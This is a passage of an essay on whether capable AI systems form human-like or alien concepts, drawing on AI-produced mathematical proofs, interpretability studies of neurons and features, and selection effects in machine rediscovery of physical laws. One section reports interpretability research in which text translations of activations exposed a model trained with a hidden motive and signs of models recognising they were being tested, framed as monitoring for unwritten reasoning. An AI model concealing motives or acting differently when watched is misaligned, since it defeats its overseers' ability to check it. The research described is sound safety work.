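The Navier–Stokes strategy is to compute an approximate solution that breaks down and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. A simple version of the idea shows that 2 has a square root between 1.414 and 1.415, because the square of 1.414 is slightly less than 2 and the square of 1.415 is slightly more. Mathematicians recognised this approach at once, although the calculation is far beyond what they could do by hand.

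In September, before any of these results, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution to the fluid problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. A theorem about smoothness would hardly change weather forecasting, and much of the problem's value lay in the methods people might develop while trying to solve it. On this view, a certain but unexplained proof can leave mathematics with fewer new concepts than a slower human proof would have.

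### Linear programming and the Hirsch conjecture

Four days after the Riemann proof, OpenAI released solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimisation. Both concern linear programming, the task of finding the best plan when the goal and every limit are weighted sums, such as maximising a factory's profit with limited labour and materials. The possible plans form a polyhedron, a flat-faced shape with one dimension for each quantity to be chosen. If there is a best plan, at least one corner of the polyhedron is among the best.

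The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, moves along the edges of a shape from corner to corner. In 1957, Warren Hirsch asked whether any two corners of a shape with *n* faces in *d* dimensions are at most *n* − *d* edges apart. A cube has six faces and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart, so it meets this limit exactly. Huiberts recounts that Francisco Santos disproved the conjecture in 2010 with a shape that needed 1.05(*n* − *d*) edges. Researchers then asked whether the distance is always below some fixed power of *n* and *d*. This became the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, and specialists disagreed about whether it was true.

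OpenAI's model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) gives the preprint's title as "Superpolynomial graph diameter of simple polytopes", where a polytope is a polyhedron of finite size. Unlike the Riemann proof, this one was written as a paper of ordinary length as well as in Lean. Every term in the title was already standard, so the result needs no new definition. Gil Kalai and Daniel Kleitman had proved in 1992 that the distance is never more than about *n* raised to a power that grows with the logarithm of *d*.

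The second result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Earlier efficient algorithms need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits, but the new one has a limit on steps that depends only on the number of variables and constraints. Because the conjecture is false, some polyhedra have corners too far apart for any walk along their edges to be short, so an efficient algorithm can't rely only on walking along edges as the simplex method does. The new algorithm has to reach the best corner some other way, though this could still be a combination of known techniques.

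Both results were less than two weeks old in early December, so it is too soon to tell whether specialists will regard the ideas behind them as new. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) describes them as part of a wave of major AI-driven results in all areas of mathematics, many on questions he had posed or studied. The number of such results also makes them harder to understand. Torres mentions that a single OpenAI release in October contained 377, most of them from a single prompt, and each would need somebody to explain it.

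Institutions have begun to ask for evidence of understanding as well as correctness. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but they can submit at most five papers, the submissions are public, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Under these experimental rules, the public list still reached 1,665 submissions in November, about twice the usual total. Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon, a new online archive for mathematics papers, requires contributors to state how much of a paper they understand.

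A video shows that one person can explain a result, which is a weak form of learnability. It does not show that the explanation matches the AI's method, or that other people could learn it.

### New combinations and new concepts

In all three fields, people supplied familiar parts and the machine could only combine them. AlphaZero could only make legal chess moves, Urania could only arrange known components, and every new object in a Lean proof must be defined in terms of existing ones. BACON's laws were similarly limited to products and ratios of the columns it received. Such a combination deserves to count as a new concept if naming it makes other things easier to explain or predict.

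Path identity passes this test, because physicists have used it to design experiments that MELVIN never proposed. Existing quantum noise theory explains the ring in the detector, so it needs no new concept. The Navier–Stokes proof follows an expected strategy, and so far the Riemann proof looks like an extreme combination of familiar mathematics. If long chains of theta lifts prove useful for other problems, mathematicians will probably develop a theory of them with its own terms, and that judgement would change.

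AlphaZero is the best candidate for a system with concepts that people lack. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the network's internal activity and selected those that were untypical of human games. The grandmasters appeared to learn them without definitions. But nobody has shown that a new term would describe these concepts better than a list of familiar considerations with unusual weights. The detectors that physicists have not yet explained may also use new concepts, though physicists took months to explain the first one and found that it used a known principle.

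Chess and Go may also be too favourable a model for the other fields. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the proof with AlphaGo's 37th move, and *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say chess and Go have been. A player can try a machine's idea in the next game and see within hours whether it works, but a detector takes years to build, and a number theorist may need years to understand the hard part of the Riemann proof. Even if the machine's concepts were equally learnable in every field, people would learn them much more slowly where practice takes years.

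## Whether concepts become less human as systems become more capable

AlphaZero was already better than the best human players when researchers searched it for concepts those players lacked. Studying one superhuman system cannot show whether concepts become less human as ability grows, because that requires comparing weaker and stronger systems on the same test. Researchers have a decade of such comparisons for image recognition and have begun to make them for language models.

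### Three forecasts

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a curve sketched by Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI, of how easy networks would be to understand as they improved. Hubinger cautions that the account is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs. Very simple models, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs, are easy to understand. Larger ones become confusing, and Olah thought this was because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Stronger networks should then become clearer again, and Olah had found the image network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until about human-level performance, after which models would move to concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

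Hubinger suspected that the final drop in Olah's forecast came from assuming an unaided human reader. An overseer helped by other AI systems might still understand the system's concepts. In the first section's terms, Olah's forecast is about whether systems' concepts will match human ones, while Hubinger's reply is about whether people can learn new ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), did not expect a period of shared concepts. He wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from the concepts people use, and he thought this was very likely already true of the 2020 language model GPT-3. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, by contrast, gives no reason for shared concepts to disappear when systems reach human level.

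Olah's curve also holds only if a system passes through human concepts as it goes from below human ability to above it. There may be many ways to reach high performance, including some that never involve anything close to human concepts. "Human level" is also not a single point, since a network can beat people at telling dog breeds apart while failing at things a child can do.

### Similarity judgements and brain recordings

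In one common nonverbal test of human-like vision, people look at three pictures, such as a hammer, a spoon and a dog, and pick the odd one out. The THINGS dataset contains about 4.7 million of these choices, made by some 12,000 people and covering 1,854 kinds of object. To give a network the same test, researchers find the two pictures it represents most similarly and count the third as its choice.

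Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues gave this test to a wide range of image networks in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2023). Random guessing would match a third of people's choices, and people disagree with one another enough that even a perfect model could match only about two-thirds. The training data and objective affected the score much more than network size or architecture, which had almost no effect. When the researchers used some of the human choices to fit a linear transformation of a network's representation, its agreement with other human choices improved. This suggests that the networks already contained much of the information that people use, but weighted it differently.

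Beyond a certain point, image networks have become worse at predicting activity in monkeys' brains as they have become more accurate. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared hundreds of networks with recordings from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, an area that primates use to recognise objects. They used a linear formula to predict the neurons' responses from each network's activity. The best predictions improved with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard recognition test, until accuracy reached about 70 per cent, where the networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Networks with higher accuracy predicted the responses less well. EVA-02, which scored above people on a version of ImageNet in 2023, predicted them no better than a small network from 2019.

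Linsley and colleagues found the same pattern. They asked people to mark the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising the object, and compared these maps with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match came from a network trained to resist deliberate tampering with its inputs, which captured about half of the variation in the human maps. The match dropped steeply for networks more accurate than this one, which relied more on background textures, watermarks and printed labels.

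This rise and fall looks like the second half of Olah's curve, but a watermark is not an alien concept, because people can see one even though they don't use it to recognise a fish. The divergence is also avoidable. When the researchers trained networks to match the human maps while learning to classify pictures, the networks' predictions of the monkey neurons also improved.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that a high score for predicting brain activity may not be enough to show that a model resembles a brain, because a model can become better at predicting neurons while working less like them. Larger language models once seemed to match human brain activity more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews an experiment that compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same design and dimensions. With that control, the benefit of size shrank or reversed.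 Part of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from larger models having more internal numbers to fit to the brain data.

A weak network can also be more human-like than a strong one. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort pictures into very few classes. They made the classes by splitting the pictures at the median along the main directions of variation in an existing network's representation, so three splits gave eight classes. Each picture's label carried at most three bits of information, compared with about ten for the usual 1,000 ImageNet categories. Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched human similarity judgements better than networks trained on all 1,000. With coarse classes, their networks also outscored every large model they tested, including CLIP and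 DINOv3, which had learned from far more data.

Classes based on raw pixel values, such as brightness, gave poor matches to brain activity, while hand-made classes based on broad differences in meaning worked about as well as the automatic ones. People's sense of similarity seems to depend heavily on a few broad divisions, such as living and non-living. Training a network to distinguish a thousand categories, or every picture from every other, puts less pressure on it to organise images around those divisions. On this account, the training task makes networks less like people, and greater ability need not have the same effect.

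Two 2025 studies in *Nature Machine Intelligence* went beyond overall scores and compared the dimensions underlying models' and people's judgments. Changde Du and colleagues collected millions of odd-one-out choices from a language model and from a model that accepts pictures as well as text, then derived 66 dimensions that explained the choices. These dimensions were mostly easy to name and resembled those derived from people. Florian Mahner and colleagues did the same for a vision network and found that it relied mainly on visual properties such as shape and texture, while people relied mainly on meaning. Several of the network's dimensions looked interpretable on their own but differed substantially from the human ones when compared directly.

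The two results are compatible because the language models learned from human writing and the vision network did not. Neither study tested a series of increasingly capable models.

### Whether people can tell what a feature detects

A representation could differ from a human one and still be easy to learn. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested this more directly. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision models. For each feature, they showed people nine pictures that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it activated, and an artificial picture designed to activate it as much as possible. Participants then either clicked where they expected the feature to activate in a new picture or described the feature in their own words.

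Earlier tests had asked people to choose which of two new pictures would activate a feature. Colin and colleagues found that people could do this partly by ruling out the wrong picture. In the original test, participants were right 83 per cent of the time for one network and 80 per cent for another. When the researchers replaced the informative examples with nearly uninformative ones, participants still scored 60 and 54 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Subtracting these baselines leaves 23 points for the first network and 26 for the second, which makes the second more interpretable by this measure.

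The clicking task avoids this shortcut. A click scores 50 where the feature's activation equals its average for the picture, and 100 where the activation is strongest. If the average falls at the 70th percentile of the heatmap, a click at the 85th percentile scores 75.

| Model | Trained on | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
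| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Unlabelled pictures | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled pictures | 71.0 | 0.43 | 3.68 |

All four newer general-purpose models were harder for participants to interpret than the older ViT-B of similar size. Participants' clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for DINOv2, yet they were most confident about that model, so a feature can seem familiar to people who have misunderstood it.

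Performance on other tasks did not predict how readable a model was. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link. Models were easier to read when their features activated in small, well-defined areas, and when the models shared people's broad categories. Agreement with people on finer similarities made no difference. ViT-B had also learned from human-chosen labels, which probably made its features easier to put into words.

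Even the lowest score is well above 50. After seeing nine examples, people could usually make a reasonable guess about a feature in any of these models. That is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's forecast, at least for vision. But the researchers chose features that mattered for recognising ImageNet objects, so participants were less likely to see features that didn't help recognise any human category.

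### Patterns that people do not see

The best-known evidence for such features comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. For instance, slightly changing the pixels of a dog picture can make a network classify it as a cat. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the network was responding to real patterns, whereas many researchers had regarded such errors as malfunctions.

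They altered every picture in a training set in this way, each towards a randomly chosen category, and relabelled it to match, so the altered dog was now labelled "cat". To a person, the labels looked random. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered ones. It was right about 63 per cent of the time on a set with ten categories, where guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The new network could have learned this only if the tiny changes contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs.

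Later work made these patterns less mysterious. Gabriel Goh showed that some but not all of the new network's accuracy came from traces of features that people can see. Haohan Wang and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks pick up very fine detail in pictures, which people see as noise or not at all. People can also perceive the changes to some extent. In experiments that Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues published in 2023, participants saw two altered versions of one picture and had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat. They chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when the changes were extremely small.

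Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. Given X-rays from one Black patient and one patient of another race, the networks picked out the Black patient 91 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the dataset. Predictions based on body mass index were right only 55 per cent of the time, and those based on the distribution of diseases 61 per cent. The networks could still identify race when the researchers had filtered the images so heavily that experts could no longer tell they were X-rays.

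Race is a human category, but the evidence the networks used to identify it was unfamiliar. William Lotter partly explained it in 2024 by showing that the networks' scores shifted with contrast settings and with how much of the body the image covered, both of which differ between groups of patients in practice. Nobody has fully explained the rest. As with the detector that sent light around an extra ring, part of what looked alien had an ordinary description.

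### Reading single neurons

Language models are the most capable systems whose concepts anyone has tried to read directly. The simplest approach is to work out what each neuron does. By 2023 this looked hopeless. When researchers at Anthropic rated neurons in a small language model for interpretability, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts.

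*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) challenges this. Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. About 90 per cent of the halves had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Many neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things had first responded to one thing and then extended to others linked to it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

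The essay also describes how Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed almost unreadable, with ordinary improvements to its architecture. Between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer then became easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. Versions of the improved network covering a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. The small ones had a single neuron for cars, and the larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This contradicts Olah's explanation of the dip in his curve, because the networks with less capacity had coarser concepts rather than more confused ones. It also suggests that concepts could become unfamiliar gradually. A network that kept subdividing its concepts would eventually distinguish kinds of car that nobody has named, though a person could probably learn them from examples.

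The percentages depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of leading models' inner workings that people understand at below 0.01 per cent. Hilton's figure and the percentages measure different things, because a person can know what each part does without knowing how the parts produce an answer. A concept that people lack would be most likely to turn up among the unexplained neuron halves. These make up 2 to 4 per cent of the total, or roughly 65,000 to 130,000 in Qwen3-32B, which has about 1.6 million neurons.

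A more controlled study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), examined what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. It used the Jacobian lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. The lens averages how small changes in the model's activity affect its output, and expresses the result as words. One neuron in a Llama model activates for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. The lens shows that the neuron contributes "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

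Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions can predict what neurons do. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and a second model used them to judge whether a neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time, but the test was easy because the alternatives were random passages, most of which have nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Descriptions were most precise for strong activations, which also had most of the effect on the model's output.

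Tigges and colleagues studied one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compares 23 to see how the number of neurons a model must keep active on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged varies with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron description per second, a person would need about 80 hours to read the descriptions for a single token in the largest model. As models grow, each concept may stay familiar while the full explanation becomes too long for anyone to follow.

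### Turning activity into text

The large laboratories have meanwhile become less ambitious about explaining models completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate problems. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic, where fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult but translating its activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on such translations, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team worries about reasoning that models do not write out, and Lindsey cites the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

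One of these translators is the natural language autoencoder from the first section. The part that describes activations in words and the part that rebuilds them from those descriptions both start as copies of the model under study. The describing part produces nonsense without preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this, the rebuilt activations recovered 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the originals. Further training, with a reward for accurate rebuilding and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting style, raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

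The descriptions correspond to something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse", rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and pushed the model's activity in the corresponding direction. About half the time, the model no longer ended the couplet with "rabbit".

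The method can also reveal things the model has not written. Anthropic tested it on a model trained to have a hidden motive, and reports that an AI auditor with these descriptions uncovered the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent without them. For 26 per cent of the problems in a common programming benchmark, the descriptions suggested that Claude recognised it was being tested. The figure for ordinary conversations was below 1 per cent. The descriptions also contain false details, though these tend to be close to the truth. For example, one description of a text about Korean history named a specific royal chronicle that the text never mentioned.

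People already have words for the ideas "this is a test" and "rabbit". A translator could treat a concept without a word in several ways, and the oscillator shows one. Suppose an activation stores the scrambled quantity *a* = *x* + *v*³, which is 67 when the position is 3 and the velocity is 4. The translator could write "position 3, velocity 4", which would be true, and the second copy could calculate 67 from it exactly. The score would be perfect, yet a reader would never learn that the model uses *a*. This would do little harm to someone who only wanted to know where the mass was, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know which states the model treats as alike.

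If no short description captures the concept, the translator can leave it out. If the concept accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, a description that ignored it could still recover 90 per cent. That is more than any current translator achieves, so the score would not reveal the omission. The translator might also use the nearest ordinary word, much as the description of the Korean text named the wrong chronicle. Readers could catch that error by checking the original text, but they have no similar way to check a distinction that only the model makes. Or the two copies could start using familiar words in a new sense. The style penalty discourages odd-looking text, but it may not catch a word that looks normal and means something else.

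Sparse autoencoders have an advantage here, although they did not reliably help the auditor find the hidden motive. A feature that matches no label stays on the list, and a researcher can study it further. A translator always returns fluent text, so nothing in the text shows where a word was missing. To look for such places, researchers could remove the part of each activation that the text fails to recover and measure whether the model's behaviour changes. If it did, and the missing part had the same effect across many situations, that part would be a candidate for a concept without a word. Researchers could then try to teach it to people by example, as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

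## How the record of rediscoveries is filtered

Ordinary research practice can hide a concept that has no name, as can a translator that always returns fluent text. Researchers decide which problems to set, when to stop and what to publish, and these decisions can make familiar concepts more common in the literature than in the systems themselves. This distortion is a selection effect, which arises because researchers are more likely to seek, notice or report some outcomes than others.

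### Five filters

Most tests start from a problem with a known answer, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether a program has succeeded. Udrescu and Tegmark, for instance, took 100 test equations for AI Feynman from a set of physics lectures. A program that recovers such equations can reach human laws. But if it found a useful quantity missing from the lectures, that would count as a failure.

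Researchers also supply the variables, and often some of the physics. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Scientists Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* (2022) describes decades of work in which researchers got programs to find textbook laws by using clean data arranged to make the patterns obvious. Sometimes the help is harder to see. Hillar and Sommer, for example, found that the scoring rule of a program supposedly built without any knowledge of physics contained Newton's second law.

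The developer then has to decide when the program is finished. A developer who expects Kepler's law will look for mistakes as long as the program produces something else, and will tend to stop once the law appears. BACON's developers, for example, debugged its early versions mainly on laws they already knew. Automated researchers can also stop too early. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) classifies the failures of an agent built on a small Gemini model. In about a quarter of them, the agent recognised evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

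Probes add another filter, because a researcher has to name a quantity before testing for it. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues looked for the axes of an ellipse in their orbit transformer because Kepler had described them.

Finally, failures often go unpublished, which makes them hard to document. One exception is *GPT-1964*, a language model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from 1900 to 1964 and released. Its download page describes the model as "mostly useless" because it learned too much from newspapers and produces only newspaper-style text.

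### What selective reporting does to the numbers

Suppose researchers carry out 1,000 training runs, and half of them produce a recognisable concept. They report 80 per cent of those runs and 10 per cent of the rest. Readers then see 400 reports of recognisable concepts and 50 of anything else, so 89 per cent of the reports show a recognisable concept.

The true odds are 1 to 1, and recognisable results are eight times as likely to be reported, so the odds among reports are 8 to 1. The effects of independent filters multiply, so if probes also made researchers three times as likely to notice a recognisable concept as an unrecognisable one, the odds would become 24 to 1, or 96 per cent of reports.

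Journalists may apply the opposite filter, because strange results make better stories than results already in textbooks. Anil Ananthaswamy's article on the gravitational-wave detectors had "bizarre" in its title, although one of the designs turned out to use a known principle. People remember AlphaGo's move 37 but not the hundred or so other moves it played in that game. To represent this filter, the last column of the table reverses the reporting rates, to 10 per cent for recognisable results and 80 per cent for the others.

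| Runs that find a recognisable concept | Share of reports if researchers favour familiar results | Share of reports if journalists favour strange ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 1% |
| 50% | 89% | 11% |
| 90% | 99% | 53% |

Someone who read only journals and someone who read only newspapers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same 1,000 runs. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Without the real rates, a reader cannot calculate the true share of rediscoveries from the published share.

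### Were the successes engineered?

Some sceptics argue that researchers engineered every machine rediscovery of a physical law. SINDy's users must supply a library of functions that contains the right terms. Lemos and colleagues built Newton's second and third laws into the network that recovered his law of gravitation. Hamiltonian neural networks, which Sam Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, learn a single function. Fixed equations then turn that function into motion that keeps its value constant, so the network conserves something like energy whatever it learns.

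General-purpose transformers had much less help, and the one Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits gave nonsensical formulas for the force. Sceptics argue that researchers first narrow the search to theories that look like physics, and the program then picks one of them. If the world itself led capable learners to human concepts, they should not need so much guidance. Collins similarly thinks that computer discovery in general works only in closed settings where people have already cleaned the data or fixed the rules.

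The usual reply is that human scientists rely on similar guidance. Students learn to prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, and physicists generally expect objects to be affected by what is near them. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends training AI to look for simple theories and explicit equations for much the same reason. If preferences for simplicity and locality were enough to lead a machine to human laws, that would support convergence, because many kinds of learner have reasons to share them.

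The disagreement therefore depends on how specific the guidance is. A preference for short formulas is as useful in chemistry as in mechanics, so it contains little information about gravity. But Newton's third law is a substantial part of the theory the network was supposed to find. Lemos and colleagues used both kinds of guidance, so their result only partly supports the reply.

"Every" is also too strong if the claim extends from laws to concepts. Researchers found traces of protein domain types in ESM-2, the value of a rook in AlphaZero, and ellipses in Liu and colleagues' transformer, although nobody designed these systems around those concepts. However, researchers found them because they were looking for them, so the choice of what to look for still filtered these cases, even though the design of the systems did not.

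### Language models have read the answers

A modern language model's training data probably include hundreds of astronomy textbooks, whereas BACON had access to none. If the model produces Kepler's law from a table of planetary data, it may have derived the law from the table or reproduced it from its training data. When training data include the answers to a test, researchers call the problem contamination.

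In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found signs that language models recall the Feynman equations Udrescu and Tegmark had used, rather than working them out from data. When they asked a small Llama model for formulas, its error on these problems dropped sharply within the first few attempts. A program learning from the data would normally improve more gradually. The variable names may be enough to identify a formula, since a table with columns for two masses, a distance and a force clearly suggests Newton's law of gravitation.

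Disguising a problem can show how much a model relies on memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a 20-billion-parameter model pairs of rival theories and asked which one reinterpreted the existing evidence. Three of the five cases came from history, and the researchers invented the other two. One version replaced every identifying name but kept the statistics on how well each theory fitted. Another removed those statistics too.

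| Case | Named | Disguised | Disguised, without statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned ordinary crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented cases (average) | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the model did well overall only when it could see the names. The paper concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the cases rather than judging them. Relativity is an exception. The model may have judged that case correctly on its merits, or it may have recognised such a famous case without the names.

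Another way to reduce contamination is to test models on work published after their training data ends. *InquiTree* (2026) did this with research tasks based on scientific papers and found that AI agents faltered on the later papers. Contamination also cannot explain the proofs that AI systems produced in November 2026, because nobody had proved those theorems before. But the systems had been trained on the mathematics they used in the proofs, so the proofs are poor evidence about which concepts a learner would develop without human help.

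### Disguised and altered laws

LLM-SRBench contains 239 problems designed to make recall less useful. For 111 of them, Shojaee and colleagues rearranged a known equation to solve for a different variable. For example, a problem based on Newton's law of gravitation could ask for the distance, *r* = √(*Gm*₁*m*₂/*F*), instead of the force. The other 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. For example, the rate of a chemical reaction might include a textbook term proportional to the concentration *A* and an invented term that depends on *A*²/(1 + β*A*⁴).

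The best system solved 31.5 per cent of the rearranged problems and 28.1 per cent of those with invented terms. These scores are weak evidence about current systems, because the language models tested were modest even for 2025. GPT-4o, also a language model, generated the invented terms and then helped to check that they were new, so other language models may find them easier to guess than terms chosen at random.

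Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, objected that a model given a rearranged law can still recall the original and do the algebra, so they changed the laws themselves. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, for instance, doubling the distance would divide the force by eight, and a model that recited Newton's law would wrongly divide it by four. They turned 12 laws into 108 altered ones and placed each in three settings, for 324 tasks. The model chooses its own experiments. In the harder settings, it cannot observe the law's output directly and has to work it out from the behaviour of a larger system whose other equations it is given.

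GPT-5, the best of the 11 models tested, found the correct form of the law in 75.9 per cent of attempts. Its score fell as the researchers altered the laws more and embedded them in more complicated systems.

| Setting | Slightly altered | Moderately altered | Heavily altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law on its own | 90.3% | 90.3% | 87.5% |
| Simple system | 92.4% | 81.9% | 64.6% |
| Complex system | 72.9% | 63.2% | 40.3% |

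Later work suggests that some of the failures come from how models conduct an investigation. Yu and colleagues had newer models record each hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, then review the whole record before giving a final answer. On NewtonBench, this improved accuracy by up to 19.9 per cent relative to the best alternative method.

These benchmarks address only some of the filters. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that NewtonBench gives the model the relevant variables. An altered law of gravitation still involves masses, a distance and a force, so a model can succeed without inventing a concept. The scoring also rewards agreement with the researchers' formula, so an unfamiliar formula that predicted almost as well would count as wrong.

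*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) scores prediction and explanation separately. In simulated worlds that differ greatly from textbook physics, a model has to submit a program that predicts motion and an account of the law in words. GPT-5.5 quickly reached excellent predictive accuracy by using flexible equations, but Claude Opus 4.7 explained the strangest worlds more accurately because it revised its explanations as it experimented. Here, too, a model that predicted well did not necessarily find the concept behind the data. However, the explanation score compares the model's account with a human expert's, so it could penalise a correct explanation in unfamiliar terms.

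Scientists also have to notice that something needs explaining. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), the first scene is a room with ordinary physics, three movable balls and a decorative grey tile. Each of 14 other scenes changes one physical law. The ordinary room is a control, because a model that reports a strange law there must be mistaken.

### Models that know nothing after a given date

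Researchers don't need to disguise the answer if the model has never read it. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and checking whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at the same company, had argued a month earlier in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that it could not. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deriving consequences from premises, generalising from many observations, and proposing a new explanation. He accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the theorems of general relativity from Einstein's premises. But he thinks Einstein needed the third kind of reasoning to reach those premises, because there were very few observations to generalise from. Zahavy argues that language models lack this third kind.

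The experiments so far have produced little more than hints. Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and described to it phenomena that physicists could already observe at the time, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a feature in *Nature*, reports that the model once generated the suggestion that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein proposed in 1905. The model did not develop the suggestion, and it mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics texts.

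Hla had also given the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, an important step towards general relativity, so even a success would have come partly from Einstein's own idea. As of late 2026, no model of this kind is known to have rediscovered relativity or quantum mechanics.

That failure is weak support for Zahavy, because these models are small and were trained on little text. Talkie, one of the larger ones, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Its developers also trained a twin on modern text, with the same design and amount of computation (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). If the twin can't solve ordinary physics problems either, talkie's failures are more likely due to its size than to the lack of later text. If the twin can solve them, it may just be reproducing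 answers from its training text.

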